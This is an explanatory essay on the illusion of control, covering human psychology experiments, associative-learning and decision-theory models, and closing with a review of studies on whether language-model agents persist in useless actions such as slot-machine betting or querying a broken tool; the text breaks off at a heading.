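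People who act often also see little of what happens when they don't act. Someone who treats 36 of 40 patients sees only four go without the drug. If 80% of patients recover with or without it, then nearly one time in five, two or fewer of the four untreated patients will recover, and the drug will seem to raise the recovery rate by about 30 percentage points or more. But about two times in five, all four will recover, and the drug will look slightly harmful. Having so few untreated patients therefore makes a fair comparison unreliable but doesn't bias it in either direction, so something else must explain why people's errors mostly favour the drug.

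### Protecting self-esteem

Clinical and social psychologists have often explained the illusion as a way of protecting self-esteem, because people like to think they caused good results. If this is right, people should overestimate their own influence more than other people's, and claim more control over welcome outcomes than unwelcome ones. Alloy and Abramson's students did judge their control differently depending on whether an outcome was welcome. But Jenkins and Ward's spectators, whose self-esteem was not at stake, gave ratings much like the players'. Orgaz and colleagues add that people develop similar illusions just from hearing that someone took a fake medicine and felt better.

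Rewards can still strengthen the illusion. In an earlier study by Benvenuti and colleagues, students claimed more control over randomly awarded points when they could exchange them for photocopy vouchers. They also clicked more, so the vouchers may have strengthened the belief by encouraging action, without pride playing a role.

### A weight that rises before it fades

Other psychologists explain the illusion by the way people and animals learn to associate events. The best-known model, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, gives a weight V to everything present in a trial. The sum of these weights is how strongly the learner expects the outcome. After each trial, the weight of everything that was present changes by

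ΔV = α × (λ − ΣV),

where λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, ΣV is the sum of the weights present, and α is the learning rate. (The full model lets α differ between cues and between outcomes.)

In the button task, the background (the room) is always present, whether or not the person presses. Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, therefore ask people to rate the room's influence as well as their own. If both weights start at 0 and α is 0.1, four trials might go as follows.

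| Trial | Expectation | Surprise (λ − ΣV) | Press weight afterwards | Background weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press, light | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Press, light | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| No press, light | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Press, dark | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The light came on after two of the three presses and in the one trial without a press, so delta P in this short record is −1/3. The press still ends up with a positive weight, because part of the credit for any surprising light that follows a press goes to the press.

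The third trial shows what eventually removes this weight. A light without a press increases only the background's weight. As the background comes to account for the light, a light after a press causes less surprise and a dark press causes more, so the weight of the press falls. For someone who presses at random, it behaves on average like this:

| Light comes on | Share of trials with a press | Press weight after 16 trials | After 40 | After 400 |
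|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

One simple rule produces the effects of both frequent outcomes and frequent actions. It also predicts that the illusion will fade with experience, and more slowly in people who rarely refrain from acting. Many experiments stop after 40 trials, when the weight is still well above zero.

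There is some evidence that false beliefs in control fade. Ten of Benvenuti and colleagues' participants worked alone for three sessions of about six and a half minutes, clicking on a coloured rectangle while points arrived regardless of what they did. Their average rating of control fell from 4.6 out of 10 after the first session to 2.3 after the second, and stayed there after the third. The group was small and its results varied widely. In the drug task of Orgaz and colleagues, by contrast, people without a gambling diagnosis still rated the drug at 57 after 100 patients. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model would have reduced the drug's weight to about 0.07 by then. A slower learning rate would keep the weight higher, and the model does not specify how a weight becomes a rating, so this result is a problem for the theory but does not refute it.

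### Giving coincidences too much weight

A different explanation is that people take all four kinds of trial into account but give the most weight to those in which the action and the outcome occur together, and the least to those in which neither occurs. Suppose someone adds up the evidence for a drug as

w₁ × (drug, recovery) − w₂ × (drug, no recovery) − w₃ × (no drug, recovery) + w₄ × (no drug, no recovery).

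The table applies this to the patient counts Shankar and colleagues used, first with all four weights set to 1 and then with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, chosen only for illustration.

| | Drug, recovery | Drug, no recovery | No drug, recovery | No drug, no recovery | Score, equal weights | Score, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery common | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Recovery rare | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 0 | −24 |
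| Drug common | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Drug rare | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | −12 |

The unequal weights produce both effects and make the frequency of recovery matter more than the frequency of treatment, as it did in the experiment. They describe the bias but don't explain where it comes from. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts that the illusion will fade with experience, whereas a person with fixed weights would be misled as much by 4,000 patients as by 40.

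A bias of this kind might help explain the main finding of Orgaz and colleagues. Of their 100 participants, 49 were in rehabilitation for pathological gambling. These gamblers rated the useless drug at 70.6 on average, against 57.2 for the rest. They gave it to 63% of patients and the others gave it to 60%, a difference too small to explain the gap in ratings. Orgaz and colleagues conclude that gamblers process information about causes differently, even outside gambling. However, the comparison group was made up of people who happened to visit the laboratory's website, and the study can't show whether a stronger illusion leads people to gamble or years of gambling strengthen the illusion.

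### Patterns that arise by chance

People might also judge the evidence well but happen to see misleading evidence. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) asked 48 people to move a hidden hand in a circle while watching a dot on a screen. In half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and in the other half it replayed a path from an earlier trial. People said they were in control in 88% of the trials where they had control and 36% of those where they did not. They were most likely to claim control over a replayed dot when its path happened to match their hand's movement closely.

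Yon and colleagues then compared two models of how people decide. In the "sensitive agent" model, the answer depends only on how well the dot matches the hand. The "grandiose agent" model adds a bias towards "yes" whatever the evidence. The sensitive model explained 66.5% of the variation in how biased people were towards claiming control, and adding the grandiose model raised this only to 66.9%. People can therefore have an illusion of control without an inflated view of their own powers. But sensitivity to chance matches may not fully explain the illusion. When Yon and colleagues used another method to simulate answers from the matches alone, the bias towards "yes" was less than a third of that in people's real answers (0.22 against 0.71 on the standard measure).

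Chance patterns explain less about the button. Suppose someone presses it in 20 of 40 trials. The delta P in their record will typically differ from zero by about 0.13, in either direction, whether the light comes on 80% of the time or 20%. Chance alone therefore gives no reason for ratings to be higher when the light is frequent. In their 2024 experiments, Chow and colleagues calculated the delta P that each participant had happened to see. It correlated with the ratings at 0.20 in one experiment and 0.29 in another, so people do respond to chance patterns, but these account for less than a tenth of the variation. The average delta P was close to zero, yet when recovery was common, the average rating was well above zero on a scale from −100 to 100.

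### Learning a useless act from someone else

Benvenuti and colleagues also studied how a false belief can pass from person to person. Their rectangle alternated between two colours. Points arrived at irregular intervals during one colour and never during the other, whatever anyone did. The first person at the computer was secretly working with the researchers and clicked only during the colour with points. A newcomer watched one session, then took over while another newcomer watched, and so on.

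In two chains of six people, the colours kept their meaning throughout. Eleven of the twelve clicked only when points were arriving, just as the first person had, and the group claimed more control than people who worked alone. In two chains of eight, the colours changed with every newcomer. These people clicked more than those who worked alone, during both colours, but did not claim significantly more control.

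People who worked alone had three sessions to lose confidence in clicking, while those in the chains had only one before someone else took over. The habit could therefore survive in a chain even if each person would eventually have given it up. No chain began with someone who received points without clicking, which would have given the next person evidence of what happens without it.

### Does teaching the scientific method help?

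If people neglect what happens without the action, explaining why scientists look at it might help. Chow and colleagues tested this with 503 people in two experiments. Everyone decided whether to give a useless drug to each of 40 fictional patients, of whom either 20% or 80% recovered. Some first read that clinical trials compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, this group also assessed three claims by fictional drug companies and learned which the evidence supported.

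Across both experiments, the instruction lowered ratings by about 7 points on the 200-point scale. Where recovery was common, people given the instruction still thought the drug worked. In Chow and colleagues' analysis, only about half of the reduction came from people giving the drug less often and so seeing more untreated patients, although they attribute all of it to this. The other half could be due to chance or to a direct effect on people's reasoning that the experiments were too small to confirm. When they presented all the results on a single screen, the instruction did reduce the illusion directly. People may find the right comparison easier when they don't have to build up the totals from memory.

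Giving people examples of the task has had mixed results. Jenkins and Ward used practice problems in which people had strong control or none. Suitable examples could remove the link between people's ratings of control and their successes, but did not make the ratings more accurate. Chow and colleagues describe a more successful method. In their study, people whose training led them to expect a high rate of recovery before they judged the drug had weaker illusions afterwards.

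### Are depressed people more accurate?

In Alloy and Abramson's experiments, students with signs of depression judged their control quite accurately. This "depressive realism" became well known, partly because it suggested that illusions of control are part of good mental health. *Illusions of causality* describes the original explanation, which was that depressed people lack the flattering biases that protect other people.

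Another possible explanation is that depressed people do less. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2009) suggest in *Depressive Realism* that a more passive person sees what happens both with and without a press, and so has more complete evidence without being any better at judging it. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* points out that this fits associative theories such as the Rescorla–Wagner model. In the calculation above, pressing 50% of the time instead of 90% halved the weight of the press after 40 trials.

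The pauses between trials may matter too. In *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgements*, Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues found the effect only when these pauses were long. They think people who are not depressed may count a pause as a time when they did not press and the light did not come on. Suppose someone presses in 20 trials and holds back in 20, and the light comes on in 15 of each. Delta P is zero. If they also count 40 pauses, the light seems to have come on in only 15 of 60 cases without a press, and delta P appears to be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A depressed person absorbed in their own thoughts might not notice the pauses, and so would avoid the mistake.

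Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell, in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, tried to create ideal conditions for depressive realism. They compared 28 clinically depressed people with 39 others, used pauses of 15 seconds, and had about half of each group dwell on their feelings beforehand. All the groups overestimated their control over the light, and neither depression nor dwelling on feelings made a significant difference. The researchers told everyone to press in some trials and hold back in others, which may have evened out any natural difference in activity. They cite a 2012 review that found almost the same overestimate in depressed and non-depressed people.

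A larger replication attempt by Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues also failed. They tested 246 online workers and 134 students and found no evidence that symptoms of depression were related to the illusion of control, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that they had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust results, and that the effect occurs only under certain conditions.

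Some studies have found that depressed people overestimate their control less than others do. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, mildly depressed volunteers rated their control over a sound from their phones as close to zero, while the others overestimated theirs. But this difference doesn't have to come from better judgement. *Depressive realism and clinical depression (2010)* reports that patients with major depression were less prone to the illusion of control largely because they perceived fewer rewards than the others did. The patients also underestimated their control when they did have it.

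## When is one's own choice evidence about what others will do?

Someone who decides to vote has some reason to expect similar people to decide the same way. The people pressing buttons in those experiments had no such reason to expect the light to come on, because they had nothing in common with it. A voter can easily go from expecting similar people to vote to thinking that their own decision causes those people to vote.

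Economists study choices of this kind with the public-goods game. Suppose four players each have one unit, which they can keep or contribute. Each contribution gives 0.4 units to each of the four players, including the contributor. Everyone chooses secretly and at the same time. A player's payoff depends on how many of the other three contribute.

| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
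| Contribute | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Keep | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Contributing gives a player 0.6 less in every column. If the others' choices neither respond to the player's choice nor correlate with it, contributing is a dominated action for anyone who cares only about their own payoff.

Suppose a player thinks that contributing raises each other player's chance of contributing by δ. This δ is a delta P in which the outcome is another player's contribution instead of a light coming on. She expects to gain 3 × 0.4 × δ, or 1.2δ, from the three other players, at a cost of 0.6, so contributing looks worthwhile if δ is above 1/2. In a group of 40 with the same return, δ only has to be above about 0.04.

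A player who makes this mistake loses 0.6, but the others gain 1.2 between them. If all four make it, each ends up with 1.6 instead of 1. In the simulations in *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), agents evolved false beliefs about their situation that helped them cooperate and left them better off as a group.

### Voters and prisoners

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide the margin of an election. A single vote had the same effect under both theories, but only one let the students imagine that by voting they could induce like-minded people to vote. More of the students who read that theory said they would vote. Quattrone and Tversky call this the voter's illusion. It is tempting because there are so many like-minded people. If 10,000 people think as I do, and my voting raises my estimate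 of each one's chance of voting by one percentage point, I can feel that my decision adds 100 votes.

In their other experiment, 38 students held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some had learned that people who live long tolerate cold better after exercise, and others had learned the opposite. Each group's tolerance shifted in the direction it associated with a long life, though bearing cold water for longer doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

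The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player relative of the public-goods game. Whatever the other player does, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) describes a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky sometimes told people what the other player had done. Almost nobody cooperated when told the other player had defected, and only about 15% did when told the other player had cooperated. When people did not know the other player's move, 37% cooperated. Not knowing the move gives no reason to cooperate to someone who would defect either way.

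Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking". *Evolving useful delusions* explains that the term means people act as though their choice could affect the other player's, without necessarily believing that it can. Alternatively, they may not think through the two cases separately until they know which one they face. Daley and Sadowski cite evidence that the result can reverse when people play many one-off games in a row, perhaps because returning a favour then becomes more important to them.

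In *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998) had one player move before the other but kept the first move secret. People cooperated more when they moved first. This is better evidence for an illusion of control than for people treating their own choice as evidence of what the other player will do, because two players resemble each other equally whoever goes first. The order should matter only to someone who feels they can still influence a choice the other person hasn't made yet.

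Kindness is an obvious alternative explanation for cooperation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Daley and Sadowski cite a study in which people defected more often when the other person had no move to make, even though their choice affected that person's payoff just as much. Cox, Karam and Murphy, in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, found that people cooperated slightly less without a human counterpart, but the difference was not significant. This result counts against kindness as the main motive. It is also hard to explain by quasi-magical thinking, since there was no like-minded person to influence.

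Daley and Sadowski's own model shows how strong the illusion would have to be if it were the only motive. Each player thinks that the other will match their choice with probability α and will otherwise choose independently. Set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0, and let x be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and y the gain from defecting against a defector. If a share P of people defect, a player cooperates when

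α > (1 − α) × [P × y + (1 − P) × x].

In one experiment they cite, 60% of people cooperated when x and y were both ¼, and 23% when x was 4 and y was 1. The model can produce the first figure if 60% of people have an α above 0.2. For the second, 23% would need an α above about 0.63, which is a lot of influence to attribute to a secret choice. Other motives probably contribute too.

### Oneself as a sample of one

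Several studies have found that people who defect are more likely to expect their partners to defect. This can be reasonable, because even someone who knows nothing about the other players has her own choice as one example of how people behave in the game.

Masel (2007), in *A Bayesian model of quasi-magical thinking can explain observed cooperation*, uses this idea to explain why people contribute in the public-goods game. In the model, players at first treat their own behaviour as evidence of what the others will do, so contributing makes them more optimistic about the others. As they watch the others play, they give less weight to their own choice as evidence, and they contribute less.

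A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose a player doesn't know what share of people contribute and keeps a tally of contributors and non-contributors, as the learner with two policies did. If the tally has a total of N before she chooses, her own choice adds one to it, and the difference between her forecasts for contributing and for keeping is

δ = 1/(N + 1).

Suppose she starts with a tally of ¼ on each side, which means she thinks that probably either nearly everyone contributes or nearly no one does. If she contributes, she expects each other player to do so with probability 1.25/1.5, or 83%. If she keeps her unit, she expects 17%. The difference, δ, is 2/3, so contributing seems to gain her 0.2. After one round she has seen four choices, including her own, so N rises to 4.5, δ drops to 0.18, and contributing seems to lose her 0.38.

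She therefore stops after a single round. If she had started with a tally of 1 on each side, δ would have been 1/3 and she would never have contributed. Real contributions usually start high and decline over many rounds. Masel argues that a Bayesian model can account for the cooperation people show, but in a realistic version players must learn from one another more slowly than they do here. A gradual decline could also have other causes, because players may come to understand the payoffs better or stop being generous to people who give nothing.

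The reasoning may also be unsound. A player who notices that she feels like contributing has already learned most of what she can infer about similar people from her own character. Whether she then acts on the feeling may add very little evidence.

Still, a player who uses herself as a sample can correct her mistake by watching the others, even if she always contributes, whereas a player who believes she influences them directly may not. Suppose the others contribute 70% of the time whatever she does, but she thinks they would contribute only 10% of the time if she stopped. Her δ is 0.6, so she always contributes and sees the 70% she expects. The equal-likelihood condition holds, and she loses 0.6 a round forever. If the others contributed less than half the time, no such belief could survive, because she would have to believe that contributing raises their rate by more than 1/2, and so expect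 a rate above 1/2.

### Copies and predictors

The players so far have been only loosely similar, if at all. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an AI agent plays against an identical copy of itself, so the two choices always match, though neither influences the other.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected you to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

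Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Taking one box is good news, because people who do so receive $990,000 on average:

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

Those who take both average

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it would bring about. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more in either case. A friend who could see inside would advise you to take both, whatever the friend saw. Causal theorists accept that people who take one box usually leave richer, but they say this is because the predictor favoured those people beforehand, not because they chose well. Evidential theorists reply that someone who knows the predictor's record and wants the million should not make the choice that almost always goes with an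 empty box.

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about when one may compare actions column by column in a payoff table. A causal theorist requires only that the action not influence which column occurs. An evidential theorist also requires that the action carry no information about the column. In the four-player game with unrelated strangers, both conditions hold, so both theorists keep the unit. Against a copy, the causal theorist defects and the evidential theorist cooperates, and neither choice requires a false belief about what influences what.

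Critics of evidential decision theory say that it recommends acting to get good news rather than to cause good outcomes, as the students who held their arms in cold water seemed to do. Its defenders can answer that once you know you are bearing the cold only to get a good result, the result is no longer a sign of good health. That answer doesn't help with a copy of yourself, because the copy would go through the same reasoning and your choice would still be evidence of what it will do.

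### What a learner settles on

A reinforcement learner doesn't choose a decision theory, but its learning rule may favour the behaviour that one of them recommends. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners that estimate the reward from each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not the outcome of its random choices. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the average rewards are

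one box: 10p
both boxes: 10p + 5.

The learner's overall average is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p. It would do best by always taking one box, for an average of 10. But whatever its current policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps trying both actions finds this out and shifts towards taking both. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and the learner ends up with an average of 5.

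Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can only settle on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on taking one box, because it no longer sees that the other action pays more. Exploration is therefore harmful here because it breaks a good habit, although it helped the learner with the dead button drop a bad one.

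In some problems, an ε-greedy learner never settles on a policy. In "Death in Damascus", for example, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects you to be in, and the only ratifiable policy is to pick a city by a fair coin toss. An ε-greedy learner cannot follow that policy because it always favours one option over the other.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it foresees each act, including the random ones, taking one box is always followed by a full box. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary MDP. A standard learner will learn to take one box if the predictor is accurate enough.

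They also give a practical example. Suppose a driverless car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful driving may look clearly better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know them to be careful, drivers may cut in front of them, which lengthens journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The random trial measured the effect of one day's driving correctly, but it could not reveal the effect of a reputation for caution. (Opponents that react to past behaviour cause a similar problem for bandit algorithms.)

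### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes idealised agents that reason more like evidential theorists. Like ordinary Bayesian agents, they predict what they will observe after each action, but they also predict their own actions, using a single set of hypotheses about a "universe" that includes them. Their choices can therefore change their beliefs about other agents.

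Two AI systems may resemble each other because they share a base model or because they arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. An agent that recognises this resemblance can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate. Against a copy, it expects mutual cooperation if it cooperates and mutual defection if it defects, so it cooperates.

The most general of these agents initially give simpler universes a higher probability. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. The agents therefore start out expecting others to be somewhat like them, much as Masel's players do, and this expectation doesn't involve any confusion about causes.

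An agent's predictions of what will happen become accurate if the true universe is among its hypotheses. The paper proves that a group of such agents approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. An agent can still be wrong about choices it never makes.

### Recognising an oblivious partner

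Suppose a self-predicting agent repeatedly plays a two-player version of the public-goods game in which each contribution pays 0.6 to both players. If both contribute, each gets 1.2, and if both keep their unit, each gets 1. A player who keeps while the other contributes gets 1.6. The agent gives probability q to its partner being a copy and 1 − q to its partner being a simple program that always contributes. It expects 1.2 from contributing and

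q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1.6 = 1.6 − 0.6q

from keeping, so it contributes if q is above 2/3.

If the partner is the simple program, both players contribute in every round, just as two copies would, so the agent never changes its belief and loses 0.4 a round. Other oblivious partners are easier to recognise. For example, a partner that contributes at random half the time will soon fail to match the agent, which shows that it isn't an exact copy.

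The agent can find out by keeping its unit once. If q is 0.7, it expects to lose 0.02 by doing so, and it has a 30% chance of discovering that it could earn 0.4 more in every later round. The test is worthwhile for any agent that values the next round at more than one-seventh of the present one.

But the agent should not decide when to run this test by tossing a coin, although that works well for the button. A true copy may toss its own coin and get the other result. The copy then contributes while the agent keeps, and the agent wrongly concludes that they are unrelated. If the agent chooses the round deliberately instead, a true copy would choose the same round.

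A causal agent needs to know only whether its partner responds to its choices, which it can test by choosing with a coin toss. An evidential agent also needs to know whether the partner reasons as it does. The coin test can't distinguish a copy in another room from the simple program, because neither responds to the agent's choices. Evidence about the partner's design may be more useful than many rounds of play.

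## Do language-model agents act as if they had control they lack?

A language model can make three kinds of mistake with a button that does nothing. It may read a record of presses and lights and judge that the button works. It may keep pressing the button at a loss, for whatever reason. Or it may say, when asked, that the button does nothing and then press it anyway. Only the first mistake is a false belief in control. The other two are wasteful even if the model has no such belief, so evidence of one kind of mistake is not evidence of another. Many of the tests used small or older models, and their results may not apply to current ones.

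### Rating a useless drug

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models a version of the drug task that psychologists use with people. They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, who recovered equally often with and without a treatment. Each model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective).

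| Model | Average rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Some of the treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and a model might reasonably use prior information about those. But invented drugs got ratings at least as high. Delta P was zero in every list, which is a bigger problem because without lists in which the drug worked, we can't tell whether the models ignored the contingency or just tend to choose high numbers. The scale described 50 as "quite effective", and Carro and colleagues concede that models may avoid extreme numbers, which would push every rating above 0.

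Unlike people in many versions of the drug task, the models read the whole record at once and gave no treatments, so they could not mislead themselves by treating too often. Their ratings show how three models, all since superseded, judged a written record, but not whether any of them would press a button that has no effect.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but its main tests are harder to interpret. In one, a model read descriptions of 18 good and 8 bad deeds by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad deeds by members of another, then picked a teammate from either community. The ratio of good to bad deeds was the same for both, yet most models favoured the larger community, while people came closer to an even split.

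This preference can be reasonable, although Mai and colleagues count it as an illusion. Someone who starts a tally with one good and one bad deed for each community would expect good behaviour 67.9% of the time (19/28) from the larger community and 66.7% (10/15) from the smaller. A model that always chooses the slightly better option would pick the larger community every time.

### Losing money at a slot machine

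In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine to see whether they would choose losing actions. Each game started with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it returned 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the stake on average. The model could stop at any time, and stopping immediately gave the best average result.

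In one version of the game, every bet was $10. In the other, the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, with a range of prompts.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
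| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% |

Part of the gap arises because a player making $10 bets can't lose $100 quickly. Lee and colleagues therefore ran three of the models again with the same maximum bet in both versions. Choosing the bet still led to more bankruptcies on average. With a maximum of $70, Gemini went bankrupt in 20% of games with fixed bets and 62% with chosen ones. When it chose, its bets were smaller on average ($47.9 against $64.5), but it played about twice as many rounds.

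They then gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one extra freedom at a time.

| How the bet is set | Average rounds | Bets again after first loss | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets it at $70 | 1.0 | 18% | 2% |
| The model picks it once, up to $70 | 1.9 | 45% | 5% |
| The model picks it every round, up to $70 | 15.9 | 100% | 85% |
| The model picks it every round, up to $100 | 15.1 | 100% | 80% |

So the damage came from being able to revise the bet after a loss, which kept the model playing. In the main experiment, LLaMA staked about $570 a game and lost about $60 when it chose its bets. With fixed bets, it staked $90 and lost $10. The individual bets were no worse when it chose them, since both losses are close to the 10% that the machine takes from any bet. Being able to revise its bets had a much smaller effect on Gemma-2-9B, raising bankruptcies from 1% to 15%.

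Some of the models' written reasoning suggests a false belief that the right bet, or the right moment, improves the 30% chance of winning. Bet size affects how much a player wins or loses, but not the chance of winning. Claude-3.5-Haiku noticed that two $5 bets had won and two $10 bets had lost, and inferred that smaller bets might help. Lee and colleagues searched for such wording across all the games and found more of it when the prompt told the model to set its own target. But they searched by keyword, with no human check on the rules, and phrases like "my strategy" may only reflect the instruction to have one. Asking a model for its chance of winning with a $5 bet and with a $50 bet would be a more direct test.

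A model may also keep betting for reasons that don't involve a belief in control. It may wrongly predict that a win is overdue. It may be trying to recover its losses, the theme that appeared most consistently in the riskier games. Or it may lack the information that the game is unfavourable, since many of the prompts left out the odds. Lee and colleagues tested this last possibility on five of the models by telling them that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose bets of up to $70, this reduced Gemini's bankruptcies from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero. LLaMA's fell only from 82% to 47%, so missing information about the odds can't fully explain that model's bankruptcies.

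### Lessons from bad luck

None of those six models is current. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested eleven newer models on a different kind of losing choice. Each model chose between two tools for a routine job. In a log of at least 180 runs of each tool, one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. Before choosing, the model read a "lesson" it had written earlier about a single run. Developers give agents such notes so the agents can learn from experience.

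When the better tool had just failed by chance and the lesson came from that failure, the models switched to the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, they switched 0.4% of the time. Qwen 3.8 Max switched most often, at 39.1%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched in these tests.

Some switches were reasonable. In half of the cases, the log didn't show whether failures were independent, so a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had just broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those cases and about 4 in the other half, where the log included a note that failures were independent.

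The reverse of this test is closer to superstition. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck and the model had written a lesson from that success, it chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it had an irrelevant note. A single lucky success therefore barely changed these models' choices, at least when they could see a long, accurate log.

### Walking into a wall

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what a model reports with what it does. They had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move around a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Moving into a wall had no effect.

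Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it about the same grid, it correctly answered in all three cases that the direction it had chosen was blocked. They picked these cases from a small set of failures, so the cases don't show how often this happens. They also asked the questions in a separate query, so the model may have worked out that the direction was blocked only when asked.

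For a broader measure, they trained small classifiers to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from the model's internal activity. They also inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each state. If g is that value, the belief-action gap of a move a is

max over a′ of E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)],

where the averages are over the states that the classifiers consider possible. The gap is zero if the model made the best move by its own apparent beliefs and values. Over 3,194 decisions, it averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Yet its position was harder to read from its activity after reasoning, so a clearer picture of the grid doesn't seem to be what improved its moves.

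The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations after reasoning, and 29% before. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25%. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

The gap can disappear in simpler tasks. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, gave gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max short problems with six possible answers. Both models always chose correctly when the prompt contained the decisive fact, but that fact included the code of the right answer, so they only had to follow it.

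### Searching with a broken tool

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool and up to eight actions. In some runs the tool was broken and returned only passages about other questions. When asked separately, the agents called 97–100% of the broken tool's results useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

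Stopping would often have helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer, it got 114 right. They found similar persistence in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Only Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable model they tested, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

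An agent that calls the last five results useless may still think the sixth could be better, with some reason, since the tool did recover in other runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked three of the smaller models how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, which is close to a false belief in control. Llama-3.1-8B did not overestimate it, and at 595 points its own estimates favoured answering at once, but it answered at only 32 of them.

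The basic prompt also didn't mention a limit on searches or a penalty for leaving a question unanswered, so another search might have seemed to have no downside. When Zhang and colleagues stated both, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last permitted action. Doubling the limit to 16 roughly doubled their searches with the broken tool and brought no more correct answers. Penalizing each search didn't make them stop sooner. A program that made the agent answer after five useless results in a row worked for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the average success rate across working and faulty tools from 50% to 60%.

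### Making the same call again

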